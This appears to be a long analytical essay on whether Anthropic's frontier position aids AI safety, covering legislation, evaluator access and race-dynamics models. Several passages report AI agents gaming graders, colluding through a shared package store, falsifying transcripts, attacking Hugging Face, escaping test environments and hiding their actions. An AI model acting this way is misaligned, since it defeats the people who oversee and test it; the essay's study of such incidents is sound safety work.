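Outsiders still depend on frontier companies for some of what they put into law. Their state laws require frameworks and incident reports that companies had already shown to be practical. No law yet gives the American government the power to block a model. A company willing to be tested first might contribute more to a law that demanding than it did in California.

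### Separating influence from presence

Successive drafts of a bill are better evidence of a company's influence than its endorsements, because a company can endorse a popular bill late without having affected it. If a provision appeared only after Anthropic proposed it, survived other companies' opposition and made the law stricter, Anthropic would deserve credit for it. SB 53 doesn't clearly meet this standard, because its sponsors already wanted what Anthropic endorsed. Lawmakers who changed their votes could also say whose advice persuaded them, and whether they would have listened to the same advice from a company behind the frontier.

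Comparing one company at different ranks could help show whether rank matters, but Anthropic's record proves little. Anthropic got its amendments to SB 1047 in 2024, when it was behind OpenAI, and failed to get its self-regulatory body in 2026, when it was at the front. We would expect the reverse if rank mattered most, but the results are hard to compare because a California senator and the Trump White House are such different audiences.

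The next Congress will be a fairer test of Anthropic's influence, since it can choose between the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and stricter bills. If it gave auditors stronger access, that would count in Anthropic's favour, because Bullock thought the company's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on that point. If it instead adopted Anthropic's high threshold for blocking a model, the company would have used real influence to weaken the law. Outsiders could judge either case more easily if Anthropic published the drafts it sends to lawmakers. In October it declined to say how widely it had circulated this draft or how lawmakers had received it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

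## Does a frontier position produce better public evidence about AI risk?

An AI company could reduce risk by telling people what it knows, even if its rivals copy none of its practices. If Anthropic publishes good evidence that its models help amateurs with biological weapons, legislators can regulate every developer and researchers can start work on defences. But this works only if the company also publishes findings that embarrass it, and if people believe what it publishes.

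### What only a developer can see

A developer can watch its models during training, see how its own staff use them, catch customers who misuse them and study models it has not released. Outsiders normally see none of this. Google's accident with hidden shortcuts was discovered through training records, and Anthropic has published the results of deliberately training Hacker Opus to cheat.

Misuse by customers is even harder to observe from outside. In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat intelligence report that covered attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. In the reply to Nathan Calvin that thezvi reprinted, Amodei cited the report as evidence that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. A university with its own copy of Claude would not have found these attempts, because they took place on Anthropic's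 service. However, readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement in distinguishing dangerous users from biologists with unusual questions.

A company with more customers would probably catch more criminals, even if its model were slightly weaker. The developer of an excellent open-weight model can't see what people do with copies they run on their own computers.

The most important thing to watch inside the company is how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has published an account of this, and its August 2026 Risk Report has a section on the dangers of automated research. One of Calvin's criticisms was that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks.

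Outsiders would probably have got this trend wrong, because the evidence for it was in unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi pointed out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. That argument fails once the internal models' scores are included.

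### How Anthropic's own account held up

The public learned this from METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its data. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report in May 2026 and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR faulted for its wording, small sample and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

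The August report did better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's report and judged that the public one "overall understates" how much research was speeding up.

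METR then made its own estimate, using about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but warned that it might apply only to well-specified tasks. Staff who used the best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves some of the same suspicion as the February survey.

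Readers can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. But in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster and reveal commercial secrets.

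Both reasons are self-serving, but the first is also a real difficulty. The further ahead a company is, the more its rivals could learn from the evidence it publishes. A leading company therefore has more to tell the public but also more reason to withhold it. A company a year behind could publish the same details about its own training with much less danger, because the leaders would already know them.

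### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI and a group of outsiders both published accounts of the company's July 2026 incident, so the two can be compared directly. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. It had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, because some of the benchmark's programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but while looking for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

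Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents then used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had apparently never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed immediately.

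Instead, the agents started a large research effort on how to fool the grader. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grader worked. Agents also found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, and investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

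OpenAI had disclosed the attack in July, and in late August it published a technical report alongside the investigators' account. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew, while the outsiders' account alarmed him much more. OpenAI's staff could read all the logs and had been able to do so for longer, but the three outside investigators gave the public a fuller description of how the agents had cooperated.

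OpenAI tightly restricted the visitors' work. They spent six days at its offices and could read the logs only there. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period up to 13 July. The visitors couldn't run the internal model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had locked it away. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, and Ajeya Cotra of METR said they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. They would have missed this finding, one of their most important, if OpenAI had held them to the original two days.

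They also could not investigate how the agents later broke into OpenAI's own computer systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI's report covered the full two months of activity, but in less depth.

The investigators also had too much to read, about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' excuses. The team noticed no lies from the model, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as saying they might not have detected any. An in-house team would also have needed AI to analyze the transcripts, but it could have spent months checking the results.

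Outsiders can also compare companies, which no single company can do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment, inventing results or hiding what they had done. Anthropic could not have produced this comparison, since its rivals would be very unlikely to show it their unreleased models.

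Government testers can also contribute evidence without owning a model, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in September with its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. But tests of a finished model can't show which part of its training caused the behaviour.

### Letting evaluators in

Embedded evaluators are meant to see what an employee sees while being as free to publish as an outsider. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September 2026. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the resulting models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority to be there, while AI evaluators currently stay only as long as the company allows. Altman promised the same arrangement at OpenAI the same day.

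Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was awkward. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic itself wrote in October that evaluators need independence and should not own shares in the company.

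On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR that is much closer to the promise. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

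METR is also allowed to tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. No other evaluator has terms this good. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

METR studied research speed under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to redact anything that was not already public. The new terms give Anthropic fewer grounds for removing evidence, and a similar finding by the embedded team would be a good test of them.

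OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that their access is "nothing like employee level". The engagements are short pilots, the assessors can't read staff messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. The terms vary:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
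|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; findings based on conversations with staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
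| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though such checks were one of the main purposes of Amodei's proposal. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, objected that the new arrangement lets the company hide what it wants. They have a grievance against their former employer, but the published terms support much of their complaint. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

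thezvi thinks that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Some compromise over secrets may be unavoidable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as showing the most sensitive records to a few auditors on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also recommend auditing a company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions. At the highest of their four levels of assurance, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they wrote in January that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

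Most public evidence, then, depends on somebody owning a frontier model, but the people who publish it need only good access to the model. The owner doesn't have to be a safety-focused company, since Google and Meta also let METR examine internal models. Anthropic's clearest contribution is to the quality of access. It promised more than any rival had promised, and by November it had delivered more than OpenAI. Its position helps because evaluators embedded in a company a year behind would learn little about the newest dangers, but it would help almost as much if Anthropic were second or third.

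### Whom people believe

A warning that AI is becoming dangerously powerful also promotes AI. When METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors could see the finding as a reason to buy those shares, even if worried readers saw it as a reason to slow down.

Decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as its strict biology filters and the delayed release of Claude Mythos, are good evidence that its leaders believe their own warnings. They are weaker evidence that the warnings are correct, because sincere people can misjudge a danger.

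Anthropic has also sometimes made its risks look smaller than they were. After Claude models broke out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations, the company wrote to Congress that the best explanation was a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later withdrew that explanation, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The August Risk Report understated how fast research was accelerating. A reader who assumed that Anthropic always exaggerates would have discounted both statements and ended up further from the truth.

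The reactions to METR's work suggest that people believe outsiders more readily than AI companies. thezvi reported that many readers of the November study revised their forecasts towards faster progress, although OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same for months. About six weeks before the study, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. Platformer similarly found in August that interest in the Hugging Face attack "roared back to life" after OpenAI let outside researchers examine it. METR's independence can't fully explain these reactions, since both reports also contained new facts.

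The investigation had some effect on powerful people as well. Amodei cited METR's account of the incident when he called for the industry to slow down, so the head of one frontier company changed his position partly because of what a non-profit had documented at another. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told reporters that the incident could prompt legislation. He believed it was unprecedented but said he couldn't be sure, because companies don't have to report such incidents. His remarks don't show whether he would have reacted differently if OpenAI's report had been the only one. Researchers could test this more directly by asking legislators and their staff about a danger before and after they read an evaluator's report, and doing the same with a company's report.

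Evaluators have their own reasons to be tactful. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues also disclosed that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages were affected. A legal right of access would relieve much of that pressure, because a company could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by refusing to let the evaluators back in.

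## Does one more frontier company speed up the race?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how to weigh a frontier company's good influence against the preparation time everyone loses because the company speeds up the race.

Suppose each extra month of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, and a leading company brings very powerful AI forward by four months. That raises the chance by 1.2 points. Unless the company's other effects lower it by at least that much, the world would have been safer without the company.

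A follower probably has less influence, but it gives rivals less reason to hurry. The table compares a leader with two possible followers.

| Company (all numbers invented) | Months it brings AI forward | Risk it adds | Risk it removes through influence | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4 | 1.2 points | 1.5 points | 0.3 points safer |
| Follower that keeps most of its influence | 1 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 0.6 points safer |
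| Follower that loses most of its influence | 1 | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 0.1 points safer |

The first follower does twice as much good as the leader, and the second does only a third as much. To choose the best position, a company would need to know how fast its influence and its effect on the field's pace each grow as it moves towards the front. Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the field, but we can't determine from this which row of the table Anthropic should be compared with.

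The harm from speeding up the field also depends on when it happens. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from, a company that sped up the field then did less harm than it seems. It brought forward both the models that researchers can learn from and the dangerous ones, so researchers might have just as much time between the two. Legislators and people working on defences against pandemics would still have less time to prepare.

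Speeding up the race does more harm late than early, since by Amodei's account an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #194* reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline scenario after METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast as before. If only a year remained, losing four months would cut the remaining time by a third.

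The calculation includes only risk. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, would also include the benefits of getting AI sooner.

### Would rivals slow down if one company left?

People who worry about competition in AI often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. In the AI version, every company would rather they all went slowly than all raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

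Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that this picture explains "almost nothing" about the problem. He thinks too many developers don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He suspects some would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history.

The dispute matters to him partly because some people think it is inherently unethical to work at a frontier company. He accepts that kind of reasoning for littering, since the world would be better off if everyone who thinks alike behaved better. But he sees very little connection between whether he leaves the race and whether anyone else does. He compares himself to someone surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, who breaks no agreement by fighting back.

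Wiblin asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would feel less pressure if Anthropic, one of perhaps five leading companies, dropped out. Karnofsky expected progress to slow, but mostly because fewer people would be working on more capable models. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expected only "a slight slowing down", since others would get the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the extra time but thought the world would be worse off overall.

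He gave no evidence that losing a competitor would affect rivals less than losing skilled workers would affect the field. He was also describing what would happen if Anthropic left in 2025, not what would have happened if it had never existed. By 2025 its rivals had studied its products and raised money to compete with them, so the race could continue without Anthropic even if Anthropic had helped to start it.

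If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the remaining companies still do better by racing after one company leaves. They have a reason to make an agreement, but a rival's departure doesn't give them that agreement. So the dilemma doesn't imply that one company could slow the race by leaving, though some critics assume it does. Karnofsky could be wrong about what his rivals want and still be right that withdrawing would change little.

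### What rivals said and did in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, is the best evidence against Karnofsky's description of his rivals. The signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that going slower would give people much-needed time, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". People at competing companies were describing their own situation, and it is close to the prisoner's dilemma that Karnofsky rejected.

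The number of signatures rose from 1,171 at an early count to 1,386 by mid-September. But most signatories don't set their company's pace, and the people who do may disagree with them.

In his plan of 12 September, Amodei put embedded evaluators first because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Until authoritarian governments joined, he wrote, American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over China.

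Three of Amodei's main competitors backed him within nine hours of his essay's appearance, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and in the evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The industry standards body Hassabis had proposed in July could eventually have coordinated a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

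Others refused. Zuckerberg argued that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace on its own, and Huang said market forces were enough (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Opinions differed even within Meta, whose chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' statement two months earlier.

David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. Both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, as Tech Trenches points out. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

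These releases don't prove that the endorsements were insincere. A company may have done most of the work on a model months before customers see it, and Altman had said that progress would still be rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI also gave something up when it paused its training in the summer and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September.

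Even before Amodei's essay, Siegler compared the quiet weeks of August to a caution period in a Formula 1 race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). Such a lull can end as soon as one company has a model ready. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were not enough.

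On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. Hours after Amodei's proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But eleven weeks after the first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted.

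So Karnofsky seems to have been too pessimistic about OpenAI, which lost time and sales by pausing, and possibly about Google. He was right about Meta. The endorsements are weaker evidence than the pauses, because they required no sacrifice and came 51 days before an election in which politicians were gaining support by promising to restrain AI.

None of these events shows a rival slowing down because another company had slowed down alone. OpenAI paused after its own accidents. But Amodei's essay may show an advantage of staying in the race. Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators the same day, while many technology leaders had rejected a 2023 open letter asking for a pause. The responses may have differed because of who was asking, or because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company.

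### A model in which each new team adds risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race for powerful AI in which teams gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum called μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

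Teams also have a level of enmity, e, which measures how much they mind losing to each other. If e is 0, they don't care who succeeds. If e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, but it has to limit its precautions because otherwise the second team could overtake it by taking fewer. The leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and so has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

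Each new team makes the race more dangerous because the top two teams tend to be closer together when there are more of them. With n teams, and μ no greater than e, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × (n + 1)).

If μ and e are both 1, adding a third team raises the chance by about eight percentage points, from 67% to 75%. Adding a sixth raises it by a little over two points, from about 83% to about 86%. In this model, Anthropic raised the chance less if it joined a crowded race late than if it became the third company in a two-company race.

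The percentages are so high because, when μ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by having the greatest possible advantage in skill. If skill matters four times as much, the full version of the formula gives 23% for two teams and 32% for three.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found an exception. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters enough, an extra team can make the race safer. In this case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Real companies are between the two cases, because they publish test scores for the models they release and keep the scores of unreleased models private.

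The model contains no dates, so it can't show whether a new company makes powerful AI arrive sooner. It describes a different harm, in which existing companies become less careful. This would add to any harm from powerful AI arriving sooner. This version of the model also treats the new company as identical to the others and doesn't allow it to change how its rivals behave, as a safety-focused company hopes to do.

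*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to allow something like this. All the teams promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes, so losing matters less and enmity falls. If the winner gave away half, and every team valued the gift as much as winning the money itself, enmity would halve. With μ at 1 and enmity down from 1 to 0.5, a race between three teams has a 53% chance of disaster, compared with 67% for two teams with no such promise. A newcomer that persuaded the others to make this promise would more than offset the danger it added by entering.

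### A model in which rivals can slow down together

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than racing. There is no danger unless the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, which risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

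A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster from racing compares with two thresholds.

| Danger of racing | What firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two thresholds | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

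The lower threshold is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets when both race instead of both keeping pace with safety. If the danger is smaller than this, firms gain by racing even when everyone does it. The upper threshold is the extra growth a firm gets from its own speed when it ignores the harm from its rival's speed. If the danger is greater than this, even a firm with a reckless rival can gain by slowing down for a while.

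Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. If the danger is 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race no matter what will race too. The problem is partly a lack of trust. A firm would lose here by setting off a race that neither firm wants, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would gain by racing even if its rival would have gone slowly.

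Firms find it easier to slow down if the danger is greater, if they care more about future profits, or if safety research moves faster. If the pace of safety research, g, rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the danger stays at 0.9, the upper threshold falls to 0.8, and all-out racing is no longer stable. A company that sped up safety research for the whole industry could therefore change whether its rivals race at all. Fudenberg and Koh don't model this directly, because g is fixed in their model.

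Pacing in this model allows firms to slow down at different times. A firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. The leader won't wait if safety research is too far behind.

Secrecy makes an agreement harder to keep. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. When the danger is in the middle range and never rises above the upper threshold, pacing can last only if the rival's response comes soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Armstrong and his colleagues found that knowing more about rivals usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once. Firms that can keep watching each other can use the same knowledge to detect cheating.

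The model has only two firms, so it can't show what happens when one more enters. With a third firm, each would have two rivals to watch and trust instead of one, which would probably make pacing harder.

Both firms also agree about how dangerous racing is. Karnofsky worries that real rivals don't, and a company that thinks the danger is tiny will act as if the danger were below the lower threshold. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern with a different method. When teams could win the race soon and cutting corners made them 1.5 times as fast, the race was a true dilemma only if recklessness carried a 33% to 78% risk of disaster. Below that range the teams did better as a group by being reckless, and above it they became careful without regulation. So the race could have become more like a dilemma between 2025 and 2026 simply because executives came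 to believe the danger was greater.

### How many months Anthropic may have added

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much Anthropic's releases or spending sped up its rivals. The available figures give only a rough idea of how large the effect could be.

Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's best model had never existed, another company would probably have built an equally capable one a few months later. So Anthropic's own models can have moved the frontier forward by a few months at most, and not at all while another company was ahead. But this leaves out Anthropic's effect on its rivals, which might have moved more slowly if they hadn't had to keep up with Anthropic or been able to learn from it.

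ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* comes closest to measuring how much followers gain from leaders. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. It compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying behind the leader. Chinese companies can train on the answers of American models, copy methods that American companies have proven, buy similar training data more cheaply, and read researchers' blog posts. They may also gain from secrets stolen by spies.

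By this estimate, following the leaders saves Chinese companies about seven months. Anthropic is responsible for only part of that, perhaps a small part, because the Chinese companies could still have followed OpenAI and Google without it. The estimate doesn't measure any speedup at the frontier itself, but ideas pass between American companies in some of the same ways, so each probably gains something from the others' work.

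The delay of the first Claude suggests that one company's restraint can hold up a race only until another company moves. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay was roughly six months, and ChatGPT set off the AI boom anyway. Releasing Claude first might have started the boom a few months earlier, so the delay could have gained the world some time, but not years.

Spending is even harder to assess. Some of the chips and engineers that Anthropic pays for would otherwise have gone to its rivals. If one of five equal leading companies disappeared, the other four could divide its chips and each have a quarter more computing power. This might speed them up only a little, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, as ChinaTalk notes. But any chips that manufacturers made only because Anthropic ordered them would count as acceleration.

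These figures are weak evidence that the effect is some months rather than several years, and they mostly come from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI makes a leading company's research much faster than everyone else's, leads could grow well beyond a few months. One company could then bring dangerous AI forward by much more than Anthropic has so far.

### How to measure acceleration

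Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures showing how the perplexity of its models had improved over time, and proposed them as a way to measure pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If every company published dated figures like these, including for unreleased models, researchers could check whether Anthropic's rivals improved faster after it released something new. The check would be imperfect because new chips and ideas can speed up every company at the same time, and pretraining perplexity misses gains from later training.

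Companies' plans would be better evidence. Each company could tell its embedded evaluators when it intends to start training and release its next models, and how much computing power it expects to use. Whenever the company changed its plan, the evaluators would record when and why. If rivals often brought a release forward or enlarged a training run in the days after an Anthropic launch, and gave the launch as their reason, Anthropic's effect on the race would be visible. The evaluators could add up the changes across companies without publishing any company's plans.

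Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model from November to January would have been a good test of whether one company's pace affects its rivals. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original date. With records from all the main companies, evaluators could see how the others reacted. If rivals kept to their plans, Karnofsky would have strong evidence that one company's withdrawal changes little. If they also slowed down, Anthropic must have been pushing them by working at full speed. If they hurried to take advantage, a company that slowed down alone would lose influence and gain the world less time than it gave up.

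## Does a company in the lead use its lead for safety?

A lead makes it easier for a company to be cautious, but it still has to choose to be. A company that is three months ahead can spend two months testing a model and fixing its faults, and still release it first. It could instead spend all three months training the next model and get further ahead.

### An experiment with 338 racers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) studied what people do when they are ahead or behind. In the experiment, 338 people played an online game in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance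 of being the last.

Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance, failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than people facing 60%, and a separate test of how much participants liked to gamble did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, which gives weaker evidence because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

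People responded most clearly to their rivals' moves. The odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). People also took fewer risks when they were ahead. When both players had just played safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048).

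The second result is fragile. It only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and it fails that test if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. It also doesn't hold for players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival; for them, a bigger lead went with slightly more unsafe play.

In the experiment, winners made unsafe moves more often than losers overall, but the rules made this almost inevitable because a player could get ahead only by making more unsafe moves than the rival. A real company can lead because it has better researchers or more chips, so the experiment doesn't show that leading companies must have been reckless.

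The players also had a selfish reason to slow down once they were ahead, because only a winner could suffer the setback. By contrast, an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, so a leading company bears only a small part of the risk it creates. Real races also have more than two competitors. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had AI models play the game in groups of three to five and found that adding rivals had no consistent effect.

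The experiment makes it a little more plausible that a lead relieves the pressure to cut corners, but it doesn't show whether any particular company will respond that way. It also gives a reason to worry about the companies that are behind. If people take more risks as they fall behind, a company's lead could make its rivals less careful even if it makes the company itself more careful.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

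The best evidence that Anthropic will give up part of a lead is the delayed release of Claude Mythos. Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026, but until their general release in June it offered them only to a limited group of partners, for defensive work. In the reply to Calvin that thezvi reprinted, Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that the delay let many companies secure their systems before models with such skills became widely available.

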